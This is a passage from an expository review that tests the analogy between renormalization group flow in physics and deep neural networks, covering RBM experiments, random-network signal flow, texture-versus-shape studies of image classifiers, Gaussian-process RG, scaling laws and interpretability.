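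De Mello Koch and colleagues also had to adjust the block averaging to match the RBM. The singular values for ordinary 2 × 2 blocks all equal 2, while the RBM's decline smoothly, so the team let the blocks overlap and chose the block size that agreed best. The frequency analysis also assumes that the hidden units form an ordered grid, which training from random weights would not be expected to produce. For the cloud images, the starting weights already performed block averaging.

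The other follow-up found almost no resemblance to RG. De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Short sighted deep learning*, repeated the experiments on a two-dimensional magnet in which every pair of spins interacts, with a strength of 1/r³ at distance r. They estimated its critical temperature as 7.7 and ran RBM flows from three starting temperatures:

| Starting temperature | Final temperature | Spin dimension | Energy dimension |
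|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 6 | 0.175 | 0.25 |
| 7.7 | 3.75 | near 0 | 1.2 |
| 14 | stays high | below 0 | no convergence |
| *Critical magnet, for comparison* | *7.7* | *0.53* | *1* |

A negative spin dimension would mean that correlations grow with distance, which is unphysical. The estimate of the critical temperature is uncertain because it assumes that the energy dimension is 1 there, and the magnetization only narrows the temperature to between 5 and 8. But the three flows ended in three different places, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact value. RBM flows are drawn to the critical point of the ordinary Ising model, but this does not hold for magnets in general.

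A stacked RBM did no better. Its hidden units correlated with scattered patches that did not grow from layer to layer. De Mello Koch and colleagues suggest that long-range interactions make it harder for an RBM to tell which spins are close together. They also report that temperature rose along the RG flow and fell along the stack. However, the RG temperatures were 6.25, 7 and 7.5, all below the input's 7.7, and a magnet below its critical temperature should cool under RG. Block averaging may have caused the same spurious initial drop here as in the earlier experiment, if that experiment started at 2.7. They warn that it is "dangerous to draw general conclusions" from a single system, which applies to the positive results as well.

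### One rule for random networks

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, gives the best answer to the structural objection. It considers the whole family of networks that random initialization could produce, rather than one trained network. Any two layers within one network have different weights, but if the weights in every layer come from the same distribution, the same rule describes how the signals' statistics change from layer to layer. The book calls the result "representation group flow", which has the same initials as renormalization group flow.

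The simplest of these statistics is K, the average squared input to a unit. In a very wide network, it obeys

K′ = C_b + C_W ⟨σ(z)²⟩

Here σ is the function each unit applies to its input, and the average is over Gaussian inputs z with variance K. C_b and C_W set the spread of the random biases and weights. For the common ReLU unit, which replaces negative inputs with zero, the average of σ(z)² is K/2, so without biases the rule is K′ = (C_W/2)K. At C_W = 2, K stays the same at any depth. At C_W = 1.8, it shrinks by a tenth per layer, and only 0.5% is left after 50 layers. This resembles an RG flow that must be tuned to reach a critical point. Narrower networks also deviate from Gaussian statistics, and the deviations grow with the ratio of depth to width.

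The flow has the repeated rule and predictable parameters that trained stacks lack, but only because the weights are initialized randomly. The rule comes from averaging over independent random weights, and training makes the weights of different layers depend on the data and on each other. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin extend their theory to training by adding equations for how the weights change and corrections for finite width, but the simple recursion describes only the network at initialization. The recursion also averages over possible networks for fixed inputs, whereas RG averages over the fine detail of one system. It can explain why some initial settings make deep networks trainable, but it can't show whether a trained layer has summarized an image the way a block spin summarizes its block.

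### Comparing the loss of information

Erdmenger and colleagues looked for a common pattern in how information changes with depth in Ising models under decimation and in networks that classify small images. In both, the KL divergence between the starting distribution and the distribution after each step rose quickly and then levelled off. In a 30-layer network trained on handwritten digits, for example, it reached 90% of its final value by about the sixth layer.

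A curve of this shape is weak evidence for a shared mechanism. It looked much the same before and after training, so it is of little use for understanding what a network learns. It also showed no change at the critical point of either the two-dimensional Ising model or the networks, although RG is best at explaining critical behaviour. As the spread of the initial weights increased, the final value rose for digits but fell from 0.60 to 0.36 for a set of colour photographs converted to greyscale. The calculation also required layers of constant width, because the divergence could become negative when the layers narrowed. Erdmenger and colleagues argue that the analogy doesn't depend on the number of units, but their argument leaves out the reduction in variables that makes RG a form of coarse-graining.

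The journal's referees raised several of these points, questioning the use of random networks, the simplicity of the experiments and the missing link to how well networks train. In their reply, Erdmenger and colleagues agreed that the experiments were very simple, added the photographs, and softened their conclusions. They also said that they had not set out to explain training and that they wanted to correct "certain exaggerated notions" about RG in the literature.

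### Building the rule into training

If trained networks don't follow an RG rule, one could try to impose it. Liaw (2025), in *A Renormalization Group Framework for Scale-Invariant Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a two-page student abstract from the AAAI conference, proposes adding an RG term to each training update. The term comes from flow equations for the weights W and biases b:

β(W) = (α − 1)W and β(b) = −αb

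The positive number α describes how a unit's output scales with its input. Each update subtracts a small multiple of β along with the usual gradient. Liaw argues that training then converges to a fixed point, where β = 0 and the features do not depend on scale.

The equations don't support this. If α is not 1, the only fixed point is a network whose weights and biases are all zero. If α is 1, every network without biases is a fixed point, so the condition doesn't favor any particular weights. Subtracting β(b) also makes the biases larger, which pushes them away from the fixed point. When α is above 1, the extra term for the weights is ordinary weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each update. Liaw gives proof sketches and leaves experiments to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the method improves training.

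## Whether networks keep what renormalization keeps

RG discards short-wavelength detail and keeps long-wavelength features, regardless of the task. A network trained to classify keeps whatever helps it predict the label. The two keep the same features only when the label depends on large-scale structure, as it does when the task is to identify which way a magnet points. Telling cotton from linen depends on fine detail that RG would discard.

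Mehta and Schwab avoided this problem by limiting their claim to learning without labels. But a network trained without labels can still differ from RG, as the RBM in Koch-Janusz and Ringel's dimer experiment did when it kept the noise.

### RG as supervised learning

Lin and Tegmark liken RG to supervised learning because someone must first say which features matter. For example, the positions and momenta of a liquid's roughly 10²³ particles affect whether Alice will burn her finger on it almost entirely through the temperature, which a very coarse description supplies. The same description would be useless for locating one particular molecule.

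The word "supervised" applies only loosely, since RG uses no labelled examples. The physicist's interest in large scales plays the role of the label. Lin and Tegmark also acknowledge an exception, the multiscale entanglement renormalization ansatz, which Bény adapted. It fits a quantum state without labels and still produces an RG flow, but only because its structure already separates the scales.

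On this view, RG and a classifier both distil information, but for different purposes. Lin and Tegmark call the choice of name a matter of semantics, and say it remains to be seen "whether or not semantics has teeth", meaning whether ideas such as fixed points can provide concrete insight into learning algorithms.

### A difference that RG erases

Lin and Tegmark illustrate their argument with a simple model of images. Each image is a brightness field φ, and each class of images has its own Hamiltonian:

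H = ∫ [y₀φ² + y₁(∇φ)² + y₂(∇²φ)² + …] d²r

The y₀ term penalizes brightness variations of every wavelength equally. The y₁ term penalizes steep slopes and the y₂ term sharp curvature, so y₂ mainly affects the shortest waves. Replacing each b × b block of pixels with its average changes the parameters to

yᵢ′ = b^(2−2i) yᵢ

With b = 2, each step multiplies y₀ by 4, leaves y₁ unchanged and divides y₂ by 4. Three steps multiply y₀ by 64 and divide y₂ by 64. Lin and Tegmark conclude that a network of modest size can classify such images from the first few parameters, provided that only the coarse-grained variables matter.

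That condition fails if two classes differ only in y₂. In this model, a wave with wavenumber k has strength proportional to 1/(y₀ + y₁k² + y₂k⁴). The table compares two classes at k = 1, a wavelength of about six pixels, with every parameter equal to 1 unless stated.

| Difference between the classes | Ratio of wave strengths, original images | Ratio after three RG steps |
|---|---|---|
| y₀ is 1 or 2 | 1.33 | 1.98 |
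| y₂ is 1 or 4 | 2.00 | 1.0007 |

After three steps, six pixels span about 50 of the original ones. At that scale a difference in y₀ stands out more than before, while the difference in y₂ has almost vanished. No later layer could restore it, because processing the coarse-grained image cannot add information about the label. A good classifier would do the opposite of RG here. Its first layer could compute differences between neighbouring pixels, which respond strongly to short waves, and later layers could average the squares of those differences over the image.

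### What trained image classifiers use

Whether this matters in practice depends on what real classifiers rely on. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly chose the texture. The view that such networks rely mainly on texture was standard for several years, and if correct, it would count heavily against the comparison with RG.

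Newer work has undermined that test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the texture filled the background as well as the object and often included parts of outlines. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a replacement test with cleaner images. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds that standard networks favour texture and that adding language to the training shifts them toward shape, but it relies on the same kind of conflicting image as the old test.

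Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces to destroy shape, and they smoothed surfaces to suppress texture.

| Share of original accuracy kept | Shuffled 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled 6 × 6 grid | Smoothed texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
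| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% |

The images were 224 pixels wide, so the pieces were about 75 pixels wide in the coarse grid and 37 in the fine one. Shuffling the large pieces destroys the overall layout, which RG would keep longest, yet it did little damage. The networks depended most on shapes a few dozen pixels across, an intermediate scale that RG doesn't single out. Shuffling also creates false edges, which may have caused some of the damage.

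The smoothing results don't show that networks can do without short wavelengths, because Burgert and colleagues used a filter that preserves edges and, at nearly the same settings, left about half of the high-frequency energy in place. Plain blurring is closer to an RG step. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the images they gave to an already trained version of CLIP. CLIP's preference for shape, initially 0.60, rose steadily with more blur. Its errors also became more like people's, with a measure of agreement rising from 0.28 to 0.37. Blurring would have changed little if the network had already been discarding fine detail.

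Fine detail also seems useful. Kim and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways and found that the more accurate ones were more sensitive to both shape and texture.

The balance varies with the task, as the objection predicts. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and that many medical classifiers relied on colour, which cannot be ranked by spatial wavelength. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes a case that suits RG better. A network trained on images of everyday objects could fit them using either high or low frequencies alone, but it generalized better from the low ones.

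Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tasks such as classifying tissue samples and fabrics. Their networks relied mostly on a few low-frequency components, although higher frequencies predicted the label better. Deleting the lowest frequencies from both training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10%. The networks had an RG-like preference for long wavelengths that reduced their accuracy on these tasks.

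Unlike these experiments, *Beyond Compression* (Kitessa and Zhao, 2026) examines activity inside the network. It tests how well a linear formula can recover the energy in each of 12 frequency bands from activity at different depths of CLIP and of DINOv2, a network trained on images alone. In every band, recovery was better at the middle layers than at the first stage or the output. If depth worked like an RG flow, the high bands should have faded steadily while the low ones survived. However, the test measures only how accessible the information is to a linear formula, so a band that becomes harder to recover may still be present in another form.

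### Replacing scale with information

One reply is that "large-scale" was always a stand-in for something more general. Koch-Janusz and Ringel choose what to keep by mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. They still coarse-grain blocks of spins, but they summarize each block with whatever variable reveals most about distant spins.

*Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (Gordon et al., 2020) formally connects this idea with RG-relevance. The two-dimensional Ising model shows why a connection is plausible. At the critical temperature, its spin correlations fade far more slowly with distance than its energy correlations, so a summary meant to predict distant spins should record a block's magnetization before its energy. RG also ranks magnetization as more relevant than energy.

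The general version of this approach is the information bottleneck, which compresses a signal while preserving information about a chosen "relevance variable". *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) contrasts it with most forms of RG, which need an ordering of the system's modes from the start. The bottleneck needs no such ordering, but someone has to choose the relevance variable. Choosing the distant surroundings gives something like RG-relevance and choosing the label gives task-relevance, so one framework covers both, though they need not preserve the same information.

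However, they agree more often than the image model suggests. Suppose a collection mixes the two classes that differ only in y₂. The fine texture of one patch is evidence of the image's class, which determines the texture everywhere else. Fine texture then carries information about distant pixels, so the information rule would keep it even though block averaging erases it. The rule would still fail for a label that depends on an isolated detail, such as a single abnormal cell in a slide of otherwise healthy tissue.

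Unlike "coarse-graining" alone, this version predicts that a network's hidden units should capture what is most informative about distant parts of the input. The dimer experiment shows that ordinary RBM training doesn't guarantee this. An objective that rewards capturing such information can produce such units, but then the experimenter has put RG's criterion into the training.

### Replacing scale with learnability

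Another reply is to drop the idea that layers coarse-grain images and instead apply RG to the functions networks compute. The review *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes this later approach from the earlier idea. *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel, 2024) is an example of the later approach.

Their starting point is that a very wide network with random weights behaves like a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A kernel specifies how strongly the outputs for any two inputs are correlated. Any function can be split into the kernel's eigenmodes, which are patterns of output across the possible inputs. Each mode has an eigenvalue λ, and a larger eigenvalue means that the network learns that pattern more easily. After training on P examples with noise level κ, the network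 reproduces on average a fraction

λ / (λ + κ/P)

of each mode in the function it is trying to learn. If κ/P is 0.01, it reproduces 99% of a mode with eigenvalue 1, half of a mode with eigenvalue 0.01, and 1% of a mode with eigenvalue 0.0001.

Jefferson and colleagues coarse-grain the network's output function. They average out the modes that the network can't learn from the available data and track how this changes the description of the remaining modes. A mode's eigenvalue replaces distance as the measure of scale, and the amount of data determines where the flow stops.

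This largely removes the conflict with task-relevance. The eigenvalues depend on the network and its inputs, not on the labels, so a label may well depend on a mode with a tiny eigenvalue. But the network won't learn that mode without more data. It would need 100 times as many examples to reproduce half of the mode with eigenvalue 0.0001. RG and the network therefore discard the same modes, at least while the kernel stays fixed. The ranking is less reliable for networks that learn new features, because their kernels change during training.

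### Scaling laws and fixed points

*Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, by Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, develops this approach into a theory of scaling laws, which describe how a network's error often falls as a power of the amount of data. They number the modes k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the largest eigenvalue down. They assume the eigenvalues fall as k^(−1−α) and the squared components of the target function as k^(−1−β). The number of modes the network can learn then grows as (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)).

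Earlier work in this line removed modes but did not rescale the ones that remained. Peraza Coppola and colleagues remove the highest modes and then stretch the numbering of the rest to fill the original range. A power law keeps its form when stretched, so with suitable rescaling the unlearnable part of the theory looks the same after each step, as a system at a fixed point should. Multiplying the data by a constant moves the boundary of what is learnable by a constant factor, and this reduces the error by a constant factor too. The error in the network's average prediction falls as

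P^(−β/(1+α))

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the values used in the main numerical tests, the exponent is −0.25, so ten times as much data cuts this error by 44%.

Real networks have finite width and other features that make them depart from a Gaussian process. Peraza Coppola and colleagues represent these departures by an interaction that couples the modes. Physicists normally use an interaction's scaling dimension to decide whether it matters, but this interaction doesn't have a single scaling dimension. On a lattice with local interactions, rescaling multiplies each interaction by a definite power of the scale factor ℓ. This interaction is non-local and couples modes however far apart their numbers are. The modes are also discrete, and rescaling changes the spacing between them from 1 to ℓ. Contributions in which two fields must share a mode therefore lose a factor of ℓ that the others keep.

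The result is a "scaling interval". For α = 0.2 and β = 1.2, the interaction grows as ℓ raised to a power between 1.4 and 2.4, depending on the contribution. An interaction is clearly relevant if its interval lies entirely above zero and clearly irrelevant if it lies entirely below. This preserves RG's classification of couplings but is less precise than a single number.

The theory makes two predictions that don't follow from just describing learning as coarse-graining. One is that networks with different interactions should approach the same scaling law as data increase. The interaction grows as the flow removes unlearnable modes, but with more data the flow stops sooner, so the interaction grows less.

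The other prediction is about how to adjust a network's settings for a smaller dataset. Peraza Coppola and colleagues simulated their model with 1000 training examples and then with 500. Keeping the same settings increased the error. When they used the RG equations to choose a new noise level and interaction strength, the smaller system's errors matched those of the larger one on the modes both systems shared, after correcting for the number of examples.

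This is much closer to a real RG flow than anything in the Ising experiments, because the equations determine how the couplings change. But the flow runs through the modes of a function and not through layers, so it doesn't support Mehta and Schwab's original idea. It also assumes power-law data and networks that depart only weakly from a Gaussian process.

### A guide to interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues have the more modest aim of using RG as a guide for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. They do not claim that networks are strictly renormalizable.

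They distinguish implicit renormalization, which a network carries out as it learns and runs, from explicit renormalization, which a researcher imposes to analyse the network. Their clearest example of the implicit kind is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages. The noise level provides a built-in scale, and the overall composition emerges before texture. Their example of the explicit kind is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features. A small autoencoder might have one feature for "scientist", while a larger one has separate features for Einstein and Turing.

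In the analogy, a researcher using such tools sets a cutoff by choosing how finely to divide the features. Greenspan and colleagues argue that this cutoff should match the finest structure the network has learned. They also want the coarse description to preserve locality, so that features that interact strongly stay close together by some measure of distance that suits the network. Otherwise the simplified description could be harder to understand than the original.

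Their most testable idea is separation of scales, meaning that small-scale features have only a limited effect on the behaviour being studied. A researcher could test this by deleting the supposedly negligible features and checking whether the network's outputs change. Greenspan and colleagues hope to prove bounds on such changes, but for now this is a research agenda. The image experiments suggest that any bound will have to specify the task, since detail that hardly affects whether a network recognizes a shirt may determine whether it can identify the fabric.
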